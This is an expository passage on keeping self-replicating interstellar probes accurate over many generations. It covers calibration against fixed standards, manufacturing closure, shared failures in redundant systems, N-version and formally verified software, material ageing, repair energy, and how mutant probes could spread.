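Suppose this delay were enough to prevent the decline. Replication would take 625 years instead of 500, so the accurate probes would fall behind Kowald's at first, then overtake them at the ninth star, 45 light years from home, after about 10,000 years. If accuracy doubled the replication time, they would take the lead at 110 light years, after 33,000 years.

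Builders who want results within a few thousand years would therefore still choose Kowald's design, while those who value distant results would choose the accurate one, even at twice the replication time. The second group would include the AI-run institutions Forethought describes, whose goals stay fixed for millions of years, and a civilisation whose star is dying. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* calls survival beyond a star's main lifetime the most obvious motive for an ancient species to explore other stars.

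People can care about the distant future even though their lives are short. For example, American rules for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain limit radiation doses for a million years. Kowald's argument might explain why many civilisations would send short-lived probes, but to explain an empty solar system it must hold for all of them, because a single exception could fill the galaxy with probes.

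### Measuring against a fixed standard

Manufacturers do not usually copy a part and hope for the best. They measure it, compare it with a specification and correct the difference. To include this in Kowald's model, suppose that each offspring first loses 5% of its parent's function and that the parent then corrects a share c of everything separating the offspring from a perfect machine:

Sₙ₊₁ = qSₙ + c(1 − qSₙ)

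Status no longer falls towards zero. It settles where a new loss and a new correction cancel, at

S* = c / (1 − q(1 − c))

With Kowald's values for q, S_d and k, the results are:

| Share of the shortfall corrected | Level at which status settles | Replication time at that level |
|---|---|---|
| None | no stable level above zero | replication stops |
| 1% | 17% | 6,200 years |
| 10% | 69% | 720 years |
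| 50% | 95% | 500 years |

The correction works because the 1 in the formula stands for the builders' original specification, which does not change from one generation to the next. If a parent used itself as the standard, it could only correct its offspring towards its own status:

Sₙ₊₁ = qSₙ + c(Sₙ − qSₙ) = Sₙ(q + c(1 − q))

The last bracket is less than 1 unless the correction is perfect, so the decline continues. Correcting 90% of the difference would reduce the loss per copy from 5% to 0.5%, and replication would stop after about 460 generations instead of 45.

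The measuring equipment could decline along with everything else. Suppose a machine with status S corrects only a share c₀S of the shortfall. If c₀ is greater than 1 − q, or 5%, its descendants' status settles at (q + c₀ − 1)/(qc₀), which is still 95% when c₀ is 50%. Otherwise, the decline never stops. This threshold resembles the one in the ribosome models.

The history of the kilogram shows why a measurement standard should not be a physical object. Until 2019, the kilogram was by definition the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over a century, the cylinder's official copies drifted from it by about 50 micrograms on average, and nobody could tell whether the copies or the original had changed. Scientists now define the kilogram by a constant of nature.

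A probe could also keep errors in length from accumulating. Atoms of a given isotope emit light at the same wavelengths everywhere, so a machine can measure a part by counting wavelengths. If each machine instead copied its parent's metal gauge, with an error of one part in a million always in the same direction, the gauge would be off by 2% after 20,000 copies. Making each new gauge by counting wavelengths would keep the error at one part in a million, just as rounding a stored voltage removes the noise before the next copy.

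Imprecise tools can also make more precise ones. In the nineteenth century, the engineer Joseph Whitworth popularised a way to make flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. Workers compare three plates in pairs and scrape away the high spots. Two plates can fit together if one is a dome and the other a bowl, but all three pairs can fit only if every plate is flat. Fabbaloo's *3d printing the key to the solar system* (2016) quotes a plan for lunar industry that relies on similar progress. The first robots would make machines like those of the 1700s, and each generation would build a more advanced one, reaching modern technology within a few decades.

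A part can be the right size and still be cracked or made of an impure alloy, so the parent must also test whether it works. Freitas and Zachary (1981) list inspection during and after manufacture among the functions of an automatic factory, and include sensors that detect worn or broken tools.

### Ellery's reply

In 2022, Ellery interpreted Kowald's catastrophe as an accumulation of mutations and proposed error-correcting codes to prevent it. But Kowald's decline happens even if every bit is correct, so a perfect code would leave q at 0.95, and the probes would still stop at the 45th generation.

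The remedy for Kowald's problem is measurement and calibration, which *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* mentions separately from codes. Ellery gives this remedy only one sentence and cites a popular history of precision engineering, but the correction formula shows that it can work if the standard stays fixed and the checks correct enough of each loss.

Protecting the description is still necessary, because the machine measures its parts against the specifications in it. If a flipped bit changed the required diameter of a bearing, the machine would make every bearing the wrong size, even with accurate instruments.

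Ellery's 2022 design also calls for six sigma quality control, an industrial standard that conventionally allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. If each of a million parts offered one opportunity for a defect, a probe would have three or four faulty parts. Quality control would therefore have to include testing the finished machine, and the parent would need spares for any parts that failed.

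A probe must also be able to reproduce all this equipment. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* notes that an industrial network without people would have to renew its own precision hardware and measuring instruments. If a probe can count wavelengths but cannot build another instrument that does so, it only delays the loss of accuracy.

### Closure

A replicator's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. A 1980 NASA summer study brought the idea into engineering. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited the results, which include a self-replicating factory for the Moon, in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains the study's three tests: whether the factory can make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. According to *More Recent Developments*, the computer scientist Michael Arbib called the need for a machine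 to make all its own components a "fixed point problem".

The lunar factory would grow from a 100-ton seed. As Freitas and Zachary describe it, robots would mine the soil, and one part of the factory would extract useful elements from it. Other parts would turn these into components and assemble them into machines.

Marinko (2026) writes in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* that the NASA study assumed a closure of about 90–96%, with the remaining parts, or "vitamins", sent from home. A lunar factory could receive these deliveries, but a distant probe would have to carry everything it could not make. If 4% of a 100-ton machine's mass came from home, each copy would use 4 tons. A 100-ton stock would then be enough for 25 copies across the whole population, and growth would stop during the fifth doubling. Even with 99.9% closure, the same stock would allow only 1,000 copies.

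Marinko, who has worked in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, argues that the missing few per cent are also the hardest parts to make. He also worries about ageing during the flight, but most of his objections are about manufacturing.

**Refractories.** Furnaces need refractory linings, which withstand extreme heat, and factories make these linings in furnaces. Marinko knows of no study that works out how to start this cycle from raw asteroid rock. Even separating the useful minerals is difficult, because the usual methods on Earth rely on gravity and water.

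A probe could bring its first furnace from home, just as a new cell inherits its first ribosomes. The furnace's lining would then have to last until the probe had made a replacement and a lining for its offspring's furnace. Extracting some metals takes little heat. Ellery proposes extracting nickel and iron from asteroids by turning them into gases with carbon monoxide, at 55 °C for nickel and 175 °C for iron. Another process in his design removes oxygen from solid metal oxides in molten salt at 900–1,000 °C, without melting the metal. Readers of Marinko's article suggested spinning the plant to replace gravity and using magnets to collect metallic iron. These ideas reduce the problem, but the replicator would still have to make refractories, because Ellery's design also needs fused silica glass and one of his ways of making silicon runs at 1,600 °C.

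Almost all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil, which formed from ancient life. Marinko accepts that glass, ceramics and mica could replace it, but they are heavier and more brittle, and coating thin wires with them requires entirely different processes.

Ellery's list of materials includes glass, ceramics and silicone plastics. The plastics are flexible and tolerate radiation well, and his process makes them from silicon, carbon monoxide and hydrogen, recycling the acid it uses. Finding carbon should not be a serious obstacle. Several readers pointed out that some asteroids contain carbon compounds, and one put the organic content of carbonaceous meteorites at about 3–5%. Of Marinko's objections, this one has the most convincing answer, although a replicator would need a small chemical industry to make the plastics.

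A modern chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Marinko doubts that anyone could shrink one to fit into a 100-ton seed, let alone the 500-kilogram seeds that some people propose. One reader, who otherwise thought the problems solvable, called chip-making by far the biggest obstacle.

Ellery would use vacuum tubes instead of chips. Tubes need only a few materials, mainly tungsten, nickel, glass and the alloy Kovar, and can be made under much less demanding conditions than chips. Because tubes are bulky, he would arrange them in analogue neural networks, which he expects to need less hardware than ordinary digital circuits.

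Analogue circuits make the computer easier to reproduce but harder to keep accurate, because error-correcting codes do not protect their connections. The parent machine would have to test each network against fixed inputs and outputs and adjust it until its outputs matched. Digital tube circuits would tolerate small errors better, but the machine would need many more tubes.

Another reader replied that living things already copy themselves completely from local materials. That shows closure is possible, but cells do it with chemistry in water, not with furnaces and electric motors. Marinko accepts that physics allows self-replicating probes, but he asks for a detailed account of every step from asteroid rock to finished machine parts, starting with something as simple as iron. Ellery's reactions provide some of those steps, but no one has yet linked them into a working machine that copies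 itself.

If full closure proves too difficult, the builders could send factory ships that never copy themselves. One reader suggested that such ships could travel from star to star, making simple probes from local material, until they ran out of the parts they could not make. Exploration would be slower and each ship's tools would have to last the whole journey, but errors could not build up over generations of factories.

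## Wear, shared failures and the cost of repair

A replicator's tools wear out, and the usual protection is to carry several of each part. If each part independently has a probability p of failing in a given year, all n of them fail in that year with probability pⁿ. Five parts with a 1% annual risk each would all fail in the same year only once in 10 billion years, on average.

This multiplication works only if the failures are independent, so that one failure makes no other more likely. A *shared failure* is a single cause, such as a design fault or a collision, that disables several redundant parts together. If it happens with probability s per year, the total yearly risk is about

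s + pⁿ

Extra parts reduce the risk from independent failures but not the risk from shared causes. If a shared cause disables every part once in 100,000 years on average, the risk from that cause stays at about one in 100,000 per year whether the machine carries five parts or fifty.

### Five sites for a billion years

Finnveden relied on independence when he allowed for accidents that daily scrubbing cannot repair, such as an earthquake that shatters a whole computer. For his five separate stores, he assumed a 0.1% chance per day of losing any one of them, and one day to replace it. That is about one accident per site every three years, which he considered pessimistic. The chance that all five fail on the same day is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. A billion years has 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so the data survives with probability

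exp(−10⁻¹⁵ × 3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 99.96%

If the five sites also share a failure that destroys them all once in a million years on average, it would strike about 1,000 times in a billion years. The chance that it never strikes in that time is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻⁴³⁴. The table shows the average time before the data is lost.

| Sites | Independent accidents only | With a shared failure once in a million years |
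|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 2,700 years | 2,700 years |
| 3 | 2.7 million years | 730,000 years |
| 4 | 2.7 billion years | 1 million years |
| 5 | 2.7 trillion years | 1 million years |

When shared failures are included, the fifth site barely reduces the risk. To keep the total risk over a billion years to 1%, shared failures would have to happen less than once every 100 billion years on average, and no builder could confirm that by observation. If a system runs for 1,000 years without a shared failure, the builder can be 95% confident only that such failures happen less than once every 330 years or so on average.

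One per million years is a reasonable rate for natural disasters on a single planet. Forethought cites an estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery, which is the same rate. It argues that machines would survive most of them. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the whole Earth mainly by raising dust that blocks sunlight for years, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. A large enough impact would still melt the surface, and the Sun will probably swallow the Earth in 7 to 8 billion years.

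Sites around different stars would not share these disasters, but repairs would take much longer. If the nearest surviving site is 5 light years away, a replacement flying at a tenth of light speed takes 50 years to arrive instead of a day. To keep Finnveden's 99.96%, each site would then have to last about 7,000 years on average instead of less than three years.

Failures can also be linked when no single event hits every copy. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* models this with a factor α, which shortens the average wait for the next fault once one has occurred. With n copies, the average time before the data is lost is

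M × (αM/t)ⁿ⁻¹

where M is the average time between faults in one copy and t is the time a repair takes. In its example, M is 1.4 million hours and t is 20 minutes. If faults are independent, α is 1 and each extra copy multiplies the lifetime by 4.2 million. At the lowest value of α that the paper considers reasonable, each extra copy multiplies it by only 10. A bug in the software that carries out repairs could have this effect, because it makes a second fault most likely just when the system is recovering from the first.

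The same paper describes a data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its work switched correctly to a backup across the river, but the backup eventually could not continue because chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it.

### The same mistake in every copy

Sites at five different stars may still run the same software. If that software contains a design fault, the same input produces the same wrong output at every site, and every copy still matches the builders' digest. One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the machine takes a majority vote of their outputs.

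In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th program.

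Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct for exact numbers but can fail when a computer rounds them. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and so did the most experienced programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion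 Laboratory.

Voting would still have helped. The published counts of joint failures imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have been wrong about 37 times in a million tests, while a single program failed 702 times on average. Voting therefore cuts errors by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong only about once, and the factor would have been several hundred.

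Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one application, and their longest program had about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

Recent experiments with AI coding agents had similar results. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the agents the original specification, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Over a million further inputs, two or more of the 48 failed on the same input 429 times, against an expected 115. The researchers traced many of these joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the groups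 never failed.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five. Replicators that all used the same AI to rewrite their software would resemble the single-model case, since identical minds can also share errors of judgement.

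A backup of a different design offers better protection than another identical copy. On the Space Shuttle, four computers ran the same flight software, and a fifth ran a program that another company had written, in case one fault stopped all four. Differences in hardware matter too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system.

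Two different programs can also guard against errors without a vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different processors control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turn red if two programs disagree. A replicator could likewise wait to start an offspring until two programs agreed, since a delay does little harm. In Knight and Leveson's data, two programs picked at random failed on the same input about 13 times in a million, so this rule would have caught at least 98% of an average program's errors.

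### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification replaces testing with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. This suits replicators because the builders can complete the proof once, before launch, and it then applies to every copy.

Until recently, proving that software behaves as its specification requires took too much work for most programs. In 2009, a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, after about 20 person-years of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines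 of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

Nobody has to read those lines, because a program checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker is small and itself verified, so an AI has almost no chance of getting a false proof accepted. Claude's proofs also cover the compiled code, so they do not rely on the compiler, where Thompson hid his flaw.

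EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the software will not crash, misuse memory or fail its built-in checks, but it could still return a wrong answer.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and model. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but notes that verified systems can still have bugs.

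A proof attempt would have exposed one of the two faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the missing angle, because the program gives a wrong answer for some points that lie on a line. It would have exposed the other, the error with cosines, only if the model included the computer's rounding, since the two comparisons agree in exact arithmetic.

A probe's builders might prove that it never mines an asteroid whose measured diameter exceeds 10 kilometres. The proof would still hold if the range finder halved every measurement, or if the sensors classed inhabited stations as asteroids. So verification can remove coding errors that all copies share, but every copy would still share any mistake in the specification.

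### Ageing on a long flight

Even a machine with perfect software and a sound design slowly changes as its materials age. Marinko lists several causes:

- Radiation knocks atoms out of place, makes materials brittle and turns some atoms into other elements.
- Atoms diffuse from one material into another, which weakens solder joints and thin films.
- Parts under a constant load slowly deform, which engineers call creep.
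- Thin whiskers of metal grow from tin and zinc surfaces and can cause short circuits.
- In a vacuum, some materials release gas, and bare metal surfaces that touch can weld together.

The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, have worked in deep space longer than any other machine. Marinko attributes their survival for about 50 years to redundancy and to switching off instruments. Barlow's probes would fly between stars for 1,000 to 2,000 years, 20 to 40 times as long as the Voyagers have lasted. A flight to Andromeda at a tenth of light speed would take 500,000 times as long as the Voyagers have lasted.

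Spare parts are a poor substitute for repair on such journeys. If parts fail at random and last τ years on average, one part survives a flight of t years with probability e^(−t/τ). To keep the risk of losing every copy of a part down to ε, a long flight needs about

N ≈ ln(1/ε) × e^(t/τ)

copies. For a 1,000-year flight with a 1% risk, the numbers are:

| Average life of one part | Copies needed |
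|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 3 |
| 500 years | 32 |
| 100 years | 100,000 |
| 50 years | 2 billion |

The number of copies needed grows exponentially with the length of the flight if nothing is repaired, but only logarithmically with regular repair, as in a scrubbed memory.

The table is also optimistic because it assumes that parts fail at random, whereas wear affects all the spares together. Whiskers can grow on circuit boards in storage as well as in use, so boards from the same batch may fail at around the same time.

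Cold slows processes that depend on heat. By the Arrhenius law, diffusion across an energy barrier of one electronvolt is more than 10³³ times slower at −173 °C than at room temperature. But displaced atoms need some heat to move back into place, so a very cold part retains more of its radiation damage, and a probe might have to warm its parts from time to time to repair them. One of Marinko's readers suggested encasing probes in ice to shield them from radiation.

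Some solids last for astronomical times, such as zircon crystals on Earth that have survived for 4.4 billion years. But a crystal has no solder joints, electrical contacts or moving parts, and a machine needs all of these to work again when it arrives.

A probe that cannot remain intact in storage has to repair itself in flight. Marinko points out that the repair equipment ages too, so the probe must also be able to renew that equipment. This is the closure problem again, except that the probe has only the material it brought along and cannot mine an asteroid for more.

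### Many probes against dust

Builders can also accept that most probes will fail and launch more of them. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, take this approach for flights to other galaxies at up to 99% of the speed of light. At that speed, a dust grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with about 800 kilojoules, the energy of a grenade, and they assume that anything larger destroys the probe. The number of probes to launch for each one expected to arrive is

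R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. This is the same exponential as for spare parts, with distance in place of time. A probe that folds up to a cross-section of one square centimetre would meet an average of 3.4 dangerous grains on the way to the farthest galaxies it could reach. That gives R = 30.7. At ten square centimetres, R would be about 700 trillion.

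Armstrong and Sandberg round 30.7 up to 40 probes per galaxy "in order to guarantee that one arrives", but 40 is too few to guarantee it. If each probe has a 1 in 30.7 chance of arriving, all 40 fail 27% of the time, and a 99% chance of at least one arrival takes 140 probes. This shortfall applies only to the farthest galaxies, and they think their dust estimate is probably too high. At 50% or 80% of light speed, each probe has a better than 1 in 2 chance of arriving, and they send two, which leaves a risk of up to 25% that both fail.

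Sending extra probes helps against dust, because each grain hits or misses at random, but it would not help against ageing, which would affect every probe on the same schedule. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that if a probe's contents can stay inert on a flight between stars, they can probably do so between galaxies. Marinko's list gives reason to doubt this. If a seal lasts 100 million years and the flight takes a billion, all 140 probes will arrive with broken seals.

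### The energy needed for repair

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_BT ln 2 of heat, where k_BT is the same thermal energy as in the Arrhenius law. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Correcting a memory error requires some erasure, because the machine must discard its record of which bit flipped.

At Finnveden's error rate, one bit in about 67 billion flips each day, and specifying which one takes about 36 bits. Five copies of a petabyte suffer 600,000 flips a day. By Landauer's bound, correcting them takes at least

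600,000 × 36 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per day

Over a billion years, this adds up to about 0.02 joules, enough to lift an apple by 2 centimetres.

Finding the errors takes far more energy, because the machine has to read every bit. At 40 kilojoules per petabyte, reading all five copies takes 200 kilojoules a day. That is about 3 billion billion times Landauer's minimum, but it averages only 2.3 watts.

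Replacing worn hardware probably takes the most. Suppose the five copies fill 250 disk drives, each of which lasts five years and takes 500 megajoules to make. The average power for each task is then:

| Task | Average power |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors, at Landauer's minimum | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts |
| Reading all five copies once a day | 2.3 watts |
| Replacing the drives | 800 watts |

A machine near a star could easily get the 800 watts it needs. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, about three square metres of solar panel would be enough. Far from any star, the machine would need fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that fusion turns about 0.375% of the fuel's mass into energy, so supplying 800 watts for a billion years would take roughly 75 tonnes of fuel if none of the energy were wasted.

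The machine would also use up 50 billion drives in that time, so it would have to recycle the old ones. Longer-lasting storage would reduce the energy and material needed. Glass plates that last 10,000 years would need replacing 2,000 times less often than the drives.

### How long the energy lasts

Every repair turns some usable energy into waste heat, and by the second law of thermodynamics no machine can turn all of that heat back into usable energy. Forethought therefore lists the end of accessible resources among the ultimate limits on a stable institution. It also lists alien civilisations and events that disrupt the whole universe, such as a "Big Rip" in which cosmic expansion tears matter apart, though it notes that standard cosmology predicts no such event.

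The Sun has enough hydrogen for about another 5 billion years. The smallest red dwarfs burn theirs so slowly that they can shine for around 10 trillion years. New stars will form more and more rarely, and the last ones should fade after roughly 100 trillion years. Forethought considers it plausible that goals could stay fixed for trillions of years, and some stars would still be shining at the end of that time.

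A machine could also store its own fuel. Running at 800 watts for a trillion years would take about 75,000 tonnes of fusion fuel, far less than the mass of a typical comet. Landauer's minimum falls in proportion to temperature, so correcting errors will need even less energy as the universe cools. Shaping and joining materials to make new parts will still take energy.

Matter itself may have a limited lifetime, because some theories predict that protons eventually decay into lighter particles. No experiment has seen this happen. Measurements at the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan imply that the average proton lifetime is more than 10³⁴ years for the kind of decay physicists have searched for most closely. If the lifetime were 10³⁴ years, a gram of matter would lose only about one proton every 30 billion years, and a machine could replace the damaged parts. After many times 10³⁴ years,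 too few protons would be left to make replacement parts.

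## Mutation and selection in a growing population

Even with codes, digests and repairs, a few altered copies will get through if the population is large enough. Most of them do no lasting harm, because an error spreads only if the altered machine can still reproduce and its offspring inherit the change. The expected number of these viable mutants is

M = N × p × v

where N is the number of copies, p the chance that a copy is altered, and v the share of altered machines that can reproduce and pass on the change.

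At 5 errors in 10 million copies, the rate low enough for one lineage to cross the galaxy, a population of 282 billion includes about 141,000 faulty copies. If one in a thousand of these is viable, 141 can found lineages of their own. Nobody has measured this viable fraction, v, for a replicator. As in von Neumann's design, v should be tiny for errors in the constructor or the copier, and close to 1 for errors in the telescopes or the policy that directs them.

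If the population triples in each round, every round adds the same expected number of altered machines to the final population, about 94,000 at this error rate if all of them are viable. A machine altered in the first round accounts for 94 billion machines by the end of the 24th, while one altered in the last round accounts only for itself, but the first round produces just two copies and the last produces 188 billion. Checking the two copies of the first round perfectly would therefore prevent as much damage, on average, as checking all 188 billion copies of the last.

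### How a small advantage spreads

So far, the mutants have copied themselves as fast as ordinary machines. But a mutant that skips a final inspection might produce 1% more offspring per round. If mutants have an advantage s (0.01 in this example), the ratio of mutants to ordinary machines grows by a factor of 1 + s per round, or (1 + s)ⁿ after n rounds. The table shows how long the descendants of one mutant among 282 billion machines would take to make up half of the population.

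| Advantage per round | Rounds until half the machines are mutants |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26,400 |
| 1% | 2,650 |
| 10% | 277 |
| 100% | 38 |

The machines would run out of stars long before 2,650 rounds of tripling. But in a full galaxy, offspring still replace machines that wear out, and the ratio changes in the same way. If each machine lasts 1,000 years, those with a 1% advantage take over in 2.65 million years.

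A new mutant can also die out by chance while it is still rare. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that in a population of constant size, a mutant with a small advantage s survives this stage with a probability of only about 2s. About 49 out of 50 mutants with a 1% advantage would therefore disappear. Chance gives a growing population much less protection against mutants, because nearly every machine leaves offspring.

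### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately molecules must copy themselves for selection to preserve the best of them. His result is the *error threshold*, the mutation rate above which selection can no longer keep a favoured description in a population.

Suppose the favoured description has L symbols, and each symbol is copied wrongly with probability u. A whole copy is then correct with probability Q = (1 − u)ᴸ. Machines with this description reproduce σ times as fast as mutants, and they make up a share x of the population. New correct copies appear at a rate of σQ for each favoured machine, while the population as a whole grows at the average rate σx + (1 − x). The share x stays constant when these two rates are equal, which gives

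x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

This ignores the rare errors that turn a mutant back into the original. The share is above zero only if Q is greater than 1/σ, and for small u that means

u < ln σ / L

The table shows the share that keeps the favoured description, for a large advantage and a small one.

| Average errors per copy (uL) | Favoured machines copy twice as fast | Favoured machines copy 1% faster |
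|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% |

For a one-gigabyte description and a twofold advantage, the threshold is about one error in 12 billion bits. Good codes can easily keep the error rate below this. The rate of 3 errors in 10²⁴ bits, which would keep the risk of any storage error in the whole population to 1%, is about 30 trillion times lower than the threshold.

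Evolution continues even when the copying error rate stays below the threshold. Selection favours whichever description copies itself fastest, so the builders' version keeps its advantage only until a faster mutant appears. Accurate copying then preserves the mutant instead. Evolution works best below the threshold, because above it further errors soon destroy any improvement.

For many of the instructions that serve a probe's purpose, no copying error rate above zero is safe. A broken telescope does not slow copying, so σ is 1, ln σ is 0, and selection does not preserve the telescope's instructions as it does the constructor's. Only accurate copying can preserve them. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of an error in these instructions, only about two lineages in a billion would still have the originals after 20,000 copies.

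### The dispute between Sagan and Tipler

The danger of mutants became part of an argument about whether other civilisations exist. *More Recent Developments* quotes Tipler's 1980 claim that any intelligent species that communicates between the stars would "eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor". He argued that the species' probes would have reached the solar system long ago. Since nobody has found any, he concluded that no such species exists.

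Carl Sagan and the astronomer William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would release such machines. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they considered self-reproducing probes too much like viruses, a danger to their makers and to any species they met. Unchecked, the probes would consume a large fraction of the galaxy's raw materials. How quickly this would happen depends on the replication rate, which Sagan and Newman assumed to be much higher than Tipler did.

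Tipler had already conceded that probes could mutate. Wiley (2011) points out in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that Tipler's original paper also argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can build in restrictions that prevent an altered machine from reproducing.

Sagan and Newman's argument explains an empty solar system only if every civilisation is prudent. Ellery objects that such social explanations cannot hold for all civilisations at all times, and that a single exception would be enough to defeat them. He also thinks replicators are too useful for anyone to give up. A reader of Centauri Dreams made a similar point about nuclear weapons, which people built in huge numbers although a war with them would be suicidal. Even if Sagan and Newman's argument doesn't explain what every civilisation does, it could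 still be good advice for one of them, depending on how small p × v can be.

### Wiley's comparison with cancer

Wiley tries to show that the risk is small by comparing probes with cells. Exploring the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, one for each star. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, which is 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. Wiley argues that, even without better engineering, the risk of a runaway probe anywhere in the galaxy should be about 100,000 times lower than one person's risk of cancer.

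Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, argue that copying a probe once is not equivalent to one cell division, because a probe probably has many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complicated software.

The objection can change the answer enormously. Roughly two in five people develop cancer at some point, so on Wiley's count the chance of a runaway probe is about one in 250,000. Suppose instead that each probe has as many error-prone parts as a human body has cells, about 30 trillion. Building 100 billion probes would then take as many steps as there are cell divisions in 300 million human lifetimes, and would produce about 120 million runaways on average. A real probe may have far fewer parts, and engineers can check them better than a body checks its cells. The comparison still gives no useful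 estimate, because the result depends almost entirely on what counts as a cell. The consequences also differ, because a tumour nearly always dies with its host, whereas a runaway probe can travel to another star.

Wiley's better arguments are that computer memory already refreshes every bit thousands of times a second with a negligible rate of uncorrected errors, and that a simple checksum might be enough to make a mutant "a still-birth". Nicholson and Forgan agree with him that the risk of mutation is not enough to rule out replicators for every civilisation.

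He also expects a very advanced civilisation to build probes at least as intelligent as humans, which would recognise badly abnormal offspring. He proposes that if a disaster seems implausible for a group of brilliant and wise human explorers, people should not expect it of probes either. This addresses the fear of a mindless machine that consumes everything. It is less reassuring about goal fidelity, since groups of intelligent humans do split, and their descendants often want different things.

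### Mutants that eat other probes

It might be easier for a mutant probe to dismantle another probe than to mine an asteroid. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj suggested this in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a 1982 set of letters in Physics Today about Tipler's argument. Probes contain a lot of refined material, and only their ability to recognise their own kind stops them from using each other for it. The Nadjs expected that ability to break down eventually, because they thought perfect self-repair would take infinite energy. But errors only need to be extremely rare, and the energy for that is modest.

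Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand developed the idea in 2005, arguing that predatory mutants could slow the exploration of the galaxy enough to explain why no probes are here. Wiley replied that predators have to catch their prey. Probes spread outwards at full speed, and predators have to stop and reproduce as often as the probes do. If a predator appears 1,000 light years behind the leading probes and its descendants advance 1% faster, they will not catch up until the leaders have travelled another 100,000 light years, the width of the galaxy. Predators could more easily catch probes that stay behind to observe a star.

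In 2019, the astronomer Duncan Forgan tested the idea with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. In their simplest form, with H for the number of prey and P for the number of predators, they are

dH/dt = aH − bHP

dP/dt = cHP − dP

The prey multiply at a rate a and die when they meet predators. The predators multiply by eating prey and die at a rate d. Both populations hold steady when there are H = d/c prey and P = a/b predators. If the predators eat too many prey, they run short of food and their numbers fall, which lets the prey recover.

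Forgan applied equations of this type to a network of stars in the part of the galaxy most suitable for life, with predator and prey probes moving between the stars. The outcome depended on how each population grew and how quickly it moved. Many of the stable outcomes still had large numbers of prey, so he concluded that predators do not explain the absence of probes. In the simple equations, the number of prey is proportional to d, so predators that last a million years would leave a hundredth as many prey as predators that wear out in 10,000 years.

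In a revised model from 2022, the mutants drive the original probes to extinction and spread through the galaxy in their place. That makes predators an even worse explanation for an empty solar system, since the total number of probes hardly falls. It is also a very bad result for the builders, because the galaxy is full of machines and none of them follows the original policy.

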